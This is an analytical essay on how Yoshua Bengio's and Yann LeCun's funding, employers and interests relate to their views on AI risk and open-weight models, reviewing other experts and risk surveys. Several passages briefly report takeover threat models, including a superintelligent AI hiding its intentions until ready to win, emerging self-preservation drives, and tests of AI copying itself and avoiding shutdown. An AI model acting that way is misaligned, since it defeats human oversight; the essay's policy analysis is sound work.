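AMI could even profit from rules that LeCun opposes. He thinks language-model agents are likely to lead to disaster and that his own design will be safer. A law that kept those agents off the market until their makers proved them safe would hold back AMI's biggest competitors, and AMI has no comparable product to lose. Someone guided only by AMI's interests might well lobby for that law. LeCun doesn't, which is some evidence that he means what he says about the freedom to do research, although the law could eventually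 apply to AMI too.

LeCun's stake in AMI bears more directly on a technical claim, that language models will not reach human-level intelligence. AMI's investors have bet a billion dollars on it. If he changed his mind, he would undermine his company and find it harder to argue that today's open models are too weak to escape control. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that at VivaTech, the Paris trade fair, he called people who expect superintelligence from language models "hypnotized". But he was already saying such things at Meta, while it was spending heavily on language models, so AMI cannot be the source of the belief.

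### What Bengio's funders want

LawZero (2025) named its first donors when it launched that June: the Future of Life Institute, Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Fortune (2025) put their gifts at $30 million. The Decoder reports that many of them belong to the effective altruism movement. The Gates Foundation added a grant in August, which LawZero said brought the total to more than $35 million. LawZero did not disclose the grant's size, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*, but the change in the total suggests roughly $5 million or less.

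The funding from Canada and Germany is much larger. LawZero (2026) announced it on 16 September as a commitment of "up to" CAN$300 million, so the final sum could be smaller. In his October letter to the staff of AI companies, Bengio wrote of more than $200 million, about the same amount in US dollars.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Who paid or promised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | Bengio's group at Mila | $1.6 million over four years | Open Philanthropy |
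| June 2025 | LawZero | About $30 million | Foundations and individual donors |
| August 2025 | LawZero | Total of over $35 million | The same donors and the Gates Foundation |
| March 2026 | AMI Labs | $1.03 billion | Nvidia, Samsung, Bezos Expeditions and other investors |
| September 2026 | LawZero | Up to CAN$300 million | Canada and Germany |

LawZero is building a system to monitor companies' AI agents, and those companies would need something like it if the law required them to prove their agents were safe. Bengio has also benefited from a policy he proposed. In 2023 he called on democratic governments to fund non-profit laboratories that would build safe AI, and three years later two such governments promised money to LawZero.

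In his October letter, Bengio tells the staff of AI companies that their work may be pushing humanity "towards the brink". He then writes that LawZero has a plan to secure "billions more" in funding but lacks time and "people like you", and that those who truly put safety first should leave their companies. He is at least open about his connection to LawZero, since readers of the letter also learn who runs and funds it. But if LeCun had written to OpenAI's engineers that language models were a dead end and AMI was hiring, most readers would have treated it as advertising.

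LawZero chose to be a non-profit to insulate itself from "market and government pressures". Canada and Germany have now promised it about six times as much as it had raised by August 2025, and they have aims of their own. In February, they signed a declaration committing themselves to "secure, resilient and sovereign AI capabilities" (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said that investing in work like LawZero's would help ensure that AI is built "on Canadian terms" (Soltys, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, 2026). LawZero will spend some of the money on an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada.

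These aims could conflict with safety. If LawZero decided that the quickest way to make AI safe was to give its methods to an American company, its two largest funders might object, because they paid for sovereign technology. In *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, Goldman (2026) reports that Bengio expects difficult decisions about whom to work with and how to share the research. LawZero has a board to help with these decisions, whose members include the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the president of the Carnegie Endowment and Bengio himself.

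Nobody owns shares in LawZero, so its growth cannot make Bengio rich the way AMI's growth could enrich LeCun. But it can give him staff, computing power and the attention of governments, which many scientists would want at least as much as money.

### LeCun before, during and after Meta

If interests explain a person's position on policy, the position should change when the interests do. LeCun supported openness, at least in research, before he worked at Meta. By the time he joined the company in December 2013, he and Bengio had founded the International Conference on Learning Representations, which put papers and their reviews online for anyone to read. LeCun had argued for that kind of open reviewing on his own website. But sharing papers is much less contentious than sharing a powerful model, and Bengio evidently believed in sharing papers without coming to support the release of every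 powerful model.

LeCun had to argue for open models within Meta. He told the journalist Steven Levy at VivaTech that Meta's leaders debated every week in 2023 whether to release Llama 2. LeCun and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, argued "vehemently" for releasing it, in French Tech Journal's words. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, finally said, "Yeah, we're going to open source Llama 2. Tell me how."

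On this account, LeCun helped to create the policy that critics later accused him of defending for his employer's sake. If he had to argue for it every week, he was not just repeating the company line. The story comes from LeCun himself and reflects well on him, and Bosworth's support suggests that there was also a business case. Even so, Meta's leaders had not settled on openness when LeCun began pressing for it.

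LeCun also lost at least one argument at Meta, when its leaders declined to take a large part in the kind of shared international model he now pursues through Project Tapestry.

Then Meta's interests changed. In 2025 Zuckerberg set up a new group, TBD Lab, to connect LeCun's research laboratory with the team that made Llama, and the laboratory was drawn into the group's short-term goals. There was also talk of restricting what researchers could publish. LeCun left, and kept calling for open models after Meta had largely stopped releasing them. If his views had followed his employer's interests, he would have come to accept more secrecy.

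Secrecy was only one of his reasons for leaving, though. He also wanted to work on world models, and he disliked the short-term goals. A scientist who cared nothing about open weights might have left for those two reasons alone. LeCun has also been less harsh toward Meta than toward Anthropic. When Levy pointed out that people no longer see Meta as carrying the torch for open AI, LeCun joked that it was "Carrying the PyTorch". PyTorch is a free software library, developed at Meta, for building neural networks. He calls Anthropic's caution medieval obscurantism. He says he is still on good terms with Zuckerberg and Bosworth, so friendship may explain the difference.

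### Bengio before LawZero

Bengio changed his mind in 2023, two years before he founded LawZero. In its launch announcement, he called the organisation the result of a "new scientific direction" he had taken in 2023. The change also went against his professional interests, because it cast doubt on the value of research he had pursued since 1986.

But people who worry about AI risk were funding Bengio long before that. In July 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $2.4 million over four years for safety research at Mila, including $1.6 million for Bengio and his colleagues at the Université de Montréal. According to Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017), the foundation thought Mila was already fairly well funded, so it asked Bengio how much more he could use productively on safety each year. He said $400,000, and it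 gave him the full amount. Open Philanthropy recommended another $2 million over two years for safety research at Mila.

Bengio therefore did have ties to safety funders when he became alarmed. But Open Philanthropy had awarded the grant more than five years earlier, and he admits that for much of the time in between he was "looking the other way" from the danger. This delay suggests that the grant did not cause his alarm. He had also told the foundation that he could use only a modest amount, which someone seeking grants would be unlikely to do.

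The grant may have influenced him less directly. Open Philanthropy wanted more experts in machine learning to know about the risks, and it hoped that Bengio and his students would join the safety research community. Perhaps he accepted the arguments more easily in 2023 because he had known some of their proponents for years. In 2017 the foundation already saw "significant overlap" between his views on AI safety and its own, so his change of mind may have been less sudden than he remembers. The remaining $800,000 went to two professors at McGill University, Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup. Pineau later led research at Meta's AI laboratory alongside LeCun, so the grant did not lead every recipient to adopt Bengio's position.

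### Choosing an employer that already agrees

Both men held their main views before they founded their present organisations, which suggests that their views led them to their institutions. Social scientists call this selection, and it is easy to mistake for the effect of an incentive. Suppose 100 researchers are split evenly over open models, and a company that publishes its models hires 20 of them. All 20 will end up supporting openness if the company hires only people who already agree with it, or if it hires at random and those who disagree slowly adopt the view of the company that pays them. A survey of the staff would give the same result in both cases. Telling them apart would require asking the researchers for their views before the company hired them and again some years later.

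Bengio's and LeCun's long public records count against the idea that Meta created LeCun's faith in openness or that LawZero created Bengio's alarm. The records cannot show whether those institutions later kept either man from changing his mind, because nobody can observe what he would have thought without them. LeCun might have more doubts by now about releasing powerful models if he had never joined Meta, and Bengio might be calmer if he had never founded a laboratory to prevent a catastrophe.

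The two men's interests probably explain why they keep their positions better than why they first adopted them. If LeCun decided that open weights had become too dangerous, he would have to tell the partners in Project Tapestry that their plan was a mistake. If Bengio decided that ordinary engineering would keep AI under control, LawZero would lose much of its purpose soon after two governments had agreed to fund it. Either man could avoid changing his mind without lying, just by examining unwelcome evidence a little more strictly than welcome evidence.

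Bengio's growing optimism fits his interests, even though his work depends on warnings about AI, because the optimism is about his own project. He told Goldman that his work at LawZero had made him "very confident" that people can build AI without hidden goals, and he admitted that few others who study catastrophic risk share that confidence. A safety laboratory attracts the most money when funders believe that the danger is grave and that the laboratory has the answer. LeCun's message suits AMI just as well, because he says that everybody else's design is a dead end, his own is safer, and the state should leave research alone. Each man's position would fit his interests equally well whether or not he sincerely believed it.

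### Motivated reasoning and a life's work

Bengio has described a bias in himself that had little to do with money. In the October letter he wrote that he could not face the possibility that his life's work might do harm, so he "fell into the trap of motivated reasoning" and believed what he needed to believe in order to carry on. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that other people would fix it in time. He could no longer believe this when ChatGPT appeared.

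Bengio told Goldman that people shut out an idea before it can form if it would damage their self-image. In his 2023 essay on the psychology of AI researchers, he wrote that most people want to see themselves as good and their work as useful, so they brush aside frightening possibilities or look for reassuring arguments. A researcher in this state never properly considers the case for danger.

If Bengio is right, the same bias could affect LeCun, who has worked on neural networks for as long and has just as much reason to want them to be good for the world. It might affect him more, since he is also publicly associated with a company and an international project.

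Bengio's account of his own motivated reasoning is good evidence that it happens to distinguished scientists, but poor evidence that his earlier view was false. People who change their minds tend to attribute their old view to bias and their new one to evidence. If Bengio decided in 2030 that his fears had been exaggerated, he could argue just as convincingly that attention from presidents and the Security Council had kept him afraid.

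Pride can also push a scientist towards alarm. When someone who helped invent deep learning says it may end the human race, he also implies that he helped invent the most important technology in history. And a pioneer who regrets his work gets more attention than one who thinks everything is going fairly well. Bengio might accept some of this. In the 2023 essay he wrote that biases most likely still affected his own thinking, and he urged people with strong positions on both sides, "including myself of course", to examine the emotions behind their certainty.

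### The accusations and the replies

LeCun has been blunter about other people's motives. He told Forlini in October 2026 that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he meant effective altruists and called their movement "super toxic" and "a complete disaster". He pointed out that Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic and Dario Amodei's sister, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy. Dario Amodei denies being an effective altruist, though he has attended the movement's events and sympathised with some of its ideas. Anthropic says its staff hold a range of views.

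LeCun was talking about Anthropic, but Open Philanthropy also funded Mila and LawZero, so his accusation applies to Bengio too, whether or not LeCun meant it to. It shows less than he suggests, because a foundation that gives money away out of fear of AI does not profit when other people become afraid. Its agenda is a belief, which may be true or false. LeCun's complaint is stronger when applied to grant recipients, who do have an incentive to keep the foundation interested. But this applies less to LawZero now that governments have promised it far more than the foundations gave.

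His other accusation is about money. At VivaTech he said that companies like Anthropic are "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal". Closed laboratories have an obvious motive to do so, since they stand to benefit when governments look harder at open models, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) observed. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has warned that such scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture.

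Anthropic answered this charge on 27 July 2026 in a statement by Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". A ban on their use by American businesses would not stop criminals, he argued, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He admitted that it would protect American AI companies from competition, but said that this had never been his goal. He asked for three other measures:

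- The United States should stop selling advanced chips to China and crack down on smuggling.
- It should act against large-scale distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a stronger one and so gets much of the ability at a fraction of the cost.
- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests before release, while weaker models from start-ups and universities would be exempt.

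This is a strong reply to what LeCun literally said, since Amodei plainly rejects a ban and gives his reasons. LeCun would have a stronger argument if he talked about effects. Most of the best open models are Chinese, and Amodei himself notes that many of the companies that distil American models publish their weights. The first two measures would therefore slow the main suppliers of open models. The third would be harder for an open model to pass, because testers would have to assume that users will remove its safeguards. Anthropic's policy could greatly reduce the number of powerful open models without banning any, and Anthropic would face less competition. But someone who sincerely feared Chinese military power and engineered viruses would ask for the same measures, so they do not reveal Amodei's motive.

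The companies' behaviour that month did not follow their interests very closely. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a cheap Chinese open model that came close to the best American ones, prompted Huang's letter. Google and OpenAI signed it, although both sell closed models and Kimi threatened their prices. On 22 July Axios described OpenAI as sharing Anthropic's position against open-model advocates, but OpenAI had signed by the 27th. Signing a letter takes very little effort, so the signatures may reflect public relations more than conviction. Still, predictions based on each company's business would have been wrong for two of the three big closed laboratories.

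Bengio argues that money makes people play down the danger, as in his 2024 remark about opponents of regulation. At Davos in 2025 he said that companies were pouring money into agents because "that's where they can make the fast buck". In the October letter he says that the heads of AI companies face pressure from shareholders and profit, and that they have often spoken about the risk without doing enough to address it. He also reports their answer, which is that OpenAI and Anthropic believe they must stay at the frontier to do any good. He thinks people are motivated to believe this because it lets them see a dangerous job as a noble one. He concedes, in the companies' defence, that they are asking for regulation themselves.

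LeCun thinks executives' financial stake in AI makes them exaggerate the danger, while Bengio thinks it makes them carry on as if the danger were small. Both could be partly right, because an executive might exaggerate in speeches and cut corners at work. But if the same interest can explain both alarm and complacency, a government can learn very little from it about how dangerous AI is.

### How much an interest should count

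A person's interests can make a claim less credible when others have to take it on trust, but they can't refute an argument that other people can examine. Suppose a locksmith tells a woman that her front door has a weak lock. He wants to sell her a new one, but that doesn't make the old one strong, and she can test it. If he tells her instead that he has heard burglars are planning to visit her street, she can't check, and his interest in selling locks is a good reason to doubt him.

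Many of the claims in this dispute can be checked regardless of who benefits from them. Nobody can recall published weights, and a company that owns a popular assistant can slant its answers, whatever Amodei gains by making the first point or LeCun by making the second. Mathematicians can check Bengio's proof about Scientist AI, and engineers can check whether agents exploit loopholes. But a government has to rely on trust when LeCun says that he has "zero concerns" about rogue AI or that engineers will know how to constrain machines nobody has built, and when Bengio writes that he has "never been more confident" of reaching AI that stays under human control.

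Medicine offers the best measurements of how much a sponsor can distort expert judgement. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that drug and medical device studies sponsored by manufacturers reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. The flaws in method that reviewers usually check for did not explain the difference.

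How much that should lower trust depends on where the extra favourable conclusions come from. In a hypothetical set of 200 drugs, half work. Independent trials reach a favourable conclusion about 60 of the drugs that work and 20 of those that don't, so a drug with a favourable conclusion has a 75% chance of working. Sponsored trials of the same drugs reach about 107 favourable conclusions, a third more than the independent trials.

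| Where the extra 27 favourable conclusions fall | Drugs that work | Drugs that don't | Chance that a favourably judged drug works |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra conclusions (independent trials) | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| In the same proportion as before | 80 | 27 | 75% |
| All on drugs that don't work | 60 | 47 | 56% |

In the last row, the sponsor's influence has destroyed most of the trial's value, but a favourable conclusion is still slightly better than a coin toss. Manufacturers may also prefer to pay for trials of drugs they already expect to succeed, which could explain part of the measured difference.

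The figure of a third is only a rough guide to Bengio and LeCun. Lundh and colleagues could compare thousands of sponsored and independent studies, but nobody can observe what LeCun would think if he had never worked in industry. A manufacturer can also shape a trial in ways that have no close parallel here, such as testing its drug against a weak competitor. On the other hand, anyone who misjudges a drug can be embarrassed by trial data within a few years, while a forecast about superhuman AI may go unchecked for decades, so bias could distort it more.

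Discounting both men's views because of their interests also does little to settle the dispute. Suppose an official gives LeCun's reassurance and Bengio's warning equal weight, then halves the weight of each because of the speaker's stake. The two still cancel out, so the official relies less on both men but is as undecided as before.

Statements that go against a person's own interests deserve more weight than those that serve them. By that standard, Bengio's alarm in 2023, when it cast doubt on his own research and he had no laboratory to promote, should count for more than his letter of October 2026. LeCun's criticism of language models should count for more when he was at Meta, which was building them, than when he is at AMI, which is trying to replace them. But that criticism is about whether language models can reach human-level intelligence. His view on whether it is safe to publish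 their weights has suited his employer or his company for most of the debate. The main exception is his last months at Meta, when he still supported openness as the company was turning away from it.

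## Do experts with the same technical beliefs back the same policies?

Bengio and LeCun differ in their technical beliefs, politics and employers, so comparing only these two men cannot show which difference matters most. Other experts share some of these traits with Bengio and some with LeCun. If beliefs about control determine which policies experts support, those who fear losing control of AI will want to restrict open weights, and those who don't will oppose restrictions.

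### Experts who fit the pattern

Dan Hendrycks, like Bengio, fears losing control of AI and wants to withhold some model weights. He directs the Center for AI Safety, which in May 2023 published a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In March 2025 he wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They call it irresponsible to publish the weights of a model that can create weapons of mass destruction, and they want independent experts to assess any model that might have this ability. They also accept that open weights have clear benefits and can help safety research. All three fear losing control of AI, but their argument for withholding weights depends on the danger of misuse, such as an amateur engineering a virus, rather than on that fear.

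On LeCun's side, Daniel Jeffries's undated essay *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again* mocks the idea of a war between people and machines. Jeffries says those who want to lock models away think the public is too stupid to be trusted with them.

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching group fast.ai, argued for a similar policy because he was concerned about concentrated power. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he warned that rules which centralise power in the name of safety could undo the gains of the Enlightenment. He would regulate high-risk applications instead, which is roughly LeCun's position too. Someone could accept this argument and still think that advanced AI will be hard to control.

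### Fear of a takeover without a ban on open weights

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, fears that superintelligent AI could destroy or permanently disempower humanity. But Buterin (2025) also argues in *d/acc* for spreading power widely. He wants people to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as air filters, vaccines and secure software, without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".

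Buterin distrusts safety laws partly because he thinks armies are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligence, and governments usually exempt their own armies. He would start with legal liability and place it on AI users as far as possible, because he thinks this puts less pressure on developers to close their models. He would also hold people liable if an AI took over their equipment and did catastrophic harm with it, which would give everyone a reason to secure their computers.

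If he became convinced that something stronger was needed, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies each signed an approval every week. The approval would cover every chip or none, so no government could exempt its own army. Ordinary laptops would not need these chips.

This is a more drastic power than a licence, and it resembles Bengio's proposal for chips that would run only approved code. Buterin's fear of AI therefore leads him to favour restricting computing power rather than publication, because he also fears whoever would be in charge of the restriction. He admits that it would work only temporarily, since whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

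Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, also fears an AI takeover. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, from August 2026, he says he is neutral on open weights and that most AI safety organisations have quietly stayed neutral too. He thinks governments hate preparing for disasters but react strongly after a small one, so campaigners should use their limited influence only on dangers where waiting for the first small disaster would be too late.

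Takeover meets his test, because a superintelligent AI would hide its intentions until it was ready to win. Criminal hacking doesn't, because if open models make it much worse, he expects billions of dollars in damage and then a ban, long before the internet collapses. He also expects AI to make biological attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, and thinks governments would panic at the first few deaths. He concedes that such attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no small attack before a much deadlier one.

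Alexander finds it reassuring that open models lag closed ones by about six months, because if the closed models are safe, people can use them during that time to prepare for the open ones. But he also says that nobody knows how to align AI, so the closed models may not be safe. And a ban after the first attack would leave criminals with the copies they already had.

A footnote to Alexander's essay gives some support to the technical explanation. He and several others objected to OpenAI's 2016 plan to be open because they assumed that advanced AI would be an algorithm and that anyone who obtained it could run a leading laboratory. They later learned that progress depends on huge amounts of computing power, so people who download a model can use it but can't easily improve it. Alexander still feared an AI takeover, but he became less opposed to openness after this other technical belief changed.

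### Support for limits without fear of a takeover

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that language models alone will not lead to human-level AI, which is also the starting point of LeCun's argument. He also thinks AI is unlikely to cause human extinction. Yet in *Where we are right now on open source and potential AI risk*, from around November 2023, Marcus objected that a giant company, evidently Meta, was pushing open models without any outside oversight. He wrote that nobody could be sure these models would not help people make biological weapons or spread misinformation. He asked for more patience in weighing the risks and benefits, but not for a ban.

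Marcus and LeCun therefore agree about the limits of language models but disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Marcus, like Bengio, treats uncertainty about harm as a reason to wait. He is also as worried about corporate power as LeCun is. He found it terrifying that one company, LeCun's employer, could "unilaterally make this decision for all of humanity". LeCun thinks a company that publishes its weights is giving power away, while Marcus thinks it is using its power to impose a risk on everyone else.

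David Evan Harris, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, called open-source AI "uniquely dangerous" in 2024, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025). He argued in Tech Policy Press against exempting open models from regulation, and he prefers to call them "unsecured". Some officials in the Trump administration also lean against open weights, according to Alexander, because China makes the best open-weight models. Someone can oppose open weights for that reason without having any view on whether AI can escape human control.

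### What the mixed cases prove

| | Wants limits on releasing some weights | Does not seek limits on releasing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fears loss of control | Bengio (2024); Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (March 2025) | Buterin (January 2025); Alexander (August 2026) |
| Does not fear it, or argues on other grounds | Marcus (about November 2023, for oversight but not a ban); Harris (2024) | LeCun (2026); Howard (November 2023); Jeffries (undated) |

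An expert's beliefs about control of AI don't alone determine which policy they back. Buterin and Alexander fear losing control of AI but don't want to restrict open weights. Marcus wants oversight of language model releases even though he is skeptical of the models and doubts that AI will cause human extinction.

But these cases don't show how often beliefs and policies go together. Suppose 100 experts fear losing control of AI and 100 do not. If 90 of those who fear it and 10 of the others want restrictions, the belief predicts the policy very well. If 50 in each group want restrictions, the belief doesn't predict the policy at all. In both situations, there would be real experts to name in all four boxes of the table.

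The mixed cases also differ from Bengio and LeCun on other technical questions. Alexander expects governments to get a warning in time to act, while Bengio fears that they won't. Marcus is less sure than LeCun that today's models are harmless. Each man's policy argument depends partly on these beliefs, so technical beliefs could still explain all of the policy disagreements. To refute that explanation, we would need two people who agreed on every technical question but disagreed about policy, and no pair in the table is close to agreeing on every technical question.

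The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chairs, suggests that experts could share technical beliefs and still back different policies. It says the benefits of publishing the weights of models too weak to be dangerous may outweigh the added risk, but that this depends on the decision-maker's risk tolerance. If risk tolerance matters even for weak models, agreement on the facts would not settle what to do about strong ones.

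Two letters from July 2026 show how fear about AI can coexist with support for openness. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports that 235 companies, including OpenAI, had signed the letter in favour of open weights by early August. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a different letter, dated four days later, in which 1,324 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The two letters are compatible because the employees' letter is about how fast companies build AI, while the companies' letter is about who may have the result. Ilya Sutskever, who also signed the employees' letter, once predicted that within a few years everyone would find it obvious that open-sourcing AI is unwise, but OpenAI, his former company, has now signed the letter supporting open weights.

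Both sides can cite the same incident as evidence. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) describes the attack on Hugging Face as a live test of Dario Amodei's warnings about powerful open models. But commercial closed models refused, for security reasons, to help Hugging Face analyse the attack, so the company used open models that it could run itself.

### Field's survey of 111 experts

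The survey closest to the technical side of this dispute is *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Severin Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 responded. They rated how well they knew various technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. Each then read one of four short passages, picked at random, and rated the statements again.

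The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control. The clusters resemble LeCun's and Bengio's positions, although LeCun expects future systems to have objectives that people will set.

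| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AI | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Human-level AI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| People can always just turn off AI that behaves badly | 35% |
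| Existing methods can produce human-level AI | 27% |

In the survey, 77% of the experts agreed that researchers should be concerned (Field's summary rounds this to 78%), and 43% agreed that others overstate the danger. These figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements, and the result isn't a clear victory for Bengio. The survey also defined human-level AI strictly, as AI that is better at science than the best human scientists.

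The bottom figure matters more for LeCun's argument. At least half of the experts thought that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe but did not agree that existing methods can produce human-level AI. Many experts evidently share LeCun's doubts about today's methods but are more worried about catastrophe than he is. If his technical beliefs explain his policy position, the important ones must be his beliefs that later systems will be controllable and that current ones do little harm.

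Field asked when people should build human-level AI, which is close to a policy question. Those who wanted it soon gave the claim that people can always turn AI off an average of 3.4 out of 5, while those who never wanted it gave the claim 1.8. Beliefs about control are therefore correlated with preferences about speed. But Field published no results on open weights or regulation, and people who are excited about AI might be quicker to believe that it can be turned off.

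Field thinks much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. The technical term for Bengio's point that staying in operation is useful for almost any goal is "instrumental convergence". Only 21% of the experts knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Among those who knew it, 29% agreed that future AI will be a tool without goals of its own, compared with 41% of the rest.

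That difference rests on about two dozen people who knew the term, and the cause could run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The passages were a small test of Field's explanation, and the experts became slightly more concerned after reading them, but the change was too small to rule out chance. A few minutes of reading may be too little to change their views. Unfamiliarity is also a poor explanation of LeCun's views, since he has argued publicly with Bengio and Russell about AI risk for years.

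The sample has other weaknesses. About one person in ten replied, and people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the study. All nine of the safety researchers' average scores are multiples of one-seventh, such as 11/7 and 13/7, which suggests that only seven of them answered those questions.

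### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tried to find out whether people would change their minds about AI risk after hearing the other side, which a survey doesn't record. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it, as they describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting events over months or a few years. The concerned group came mainly from AI safety and related research, and many were suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

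The sceptical and concerned participants estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse so deep that humanity would not recover for a million years. For eight weeks they read, debated online and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the typical concerned participant 31.

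| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Neither group changed its forecasts much. Six concerned participants lowered theirs, but three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4 appeared, not because a sceptic had persuaded them. Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably explains little of the gap between their forecasts.

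Rosenberg and colleagues then looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would worry more if the answer was yes, and the concerned group would worry less if it was no. But by the participants' own estimates, learning the answer would narrow a typical gap only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. Most of their disagreement was about what would happen after 2030.

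Both groups put the chance of AI that beats people at nearly all valuable mental work by 2100 at about 90%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. This difference in timing helps explain why their thousand-year forecasts were so close. The very bad outcomes in that question also included a large loss of human wellbeing, which sceptics found easier to imagine than extinction.

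These forecasts reflected different habits of thought. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned participants started from the fact that many species died out after humans arrived. LeCun and Bengio seem to differ in much the same way, since LeCun prefers engineering experience and Bengio relies on the loophole argument.

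The experiment also produced evidence that people who disagree widely about risk can agree about policy. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying deserved the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. Another said that sceptics considered 1% a high risk. These were remarks by two people, but they suggest that Bengio could change LeCun's position on policy without persuading him that the risk is anywhere near 20%, provided LeCun's risk tolerance is as low as theirs.

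The participants made their forecasts when GPT-4 was new, and AI has since improved faster than many of them expected. In an earlier tournament in 2022, for example, superforecasters predicted that an AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and AI experts predicted 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. The superforecasters were further off, but accuracy on this question may be a poor guide to accuracy in forecasting extinction.

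Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment. The closest follow-up is the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel of AI experts and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in a survey from April and May 2026, both groups expected AI to have a greater impact than they had expected nine months earlier. That impact could be good or bad, so the survey doesn't show that the sceptics have been persuaded that AI is dangerous.

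### Surveys of thousands of researchers

The December 2023 figure that Bengio cites, a median 5% chance of extinction-level harm, comes from a much larger survey by AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 took part. The 5% is the median of 1,321 participants' estimates of how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The average estimate was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The average is about three times the median because a minority gave very high figures.

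*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) notes that between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question. Many would therefore reject the tiny probability that others attribute to LeCun, but at least half of those who answered the extinction question put the risk at 5% or less, compared with Bengio's 20%.

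Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the survey. In *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he told Scientific American that many questions came from a "doomer" perspective. To answer some of them, researchers had to assume that somebody will eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task, which not every researcher believes. He also doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risks carefully. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took the survey but later regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

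Dietterich is right that a question can put an idea in people's heads, and that asking thousands of people to guess doesn't turn their guesses into measurements. But respondents didn't have to assume such a machine to answer the question that produced the 5% figure, so anyone who thought it impossible could have answered zero. Grace replied that it is worth knowing whether most researchers consider the risk a concern, and a rough answer may be enough for that.

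The results also depend on who answers. Critics pointed out that AI Impacts has received money from effective altruist funders, and Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face objected that it had left out conferences on AI ethics. In an extreme case of selection, the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a similar question beforehand, and the average answer was 50.5%.

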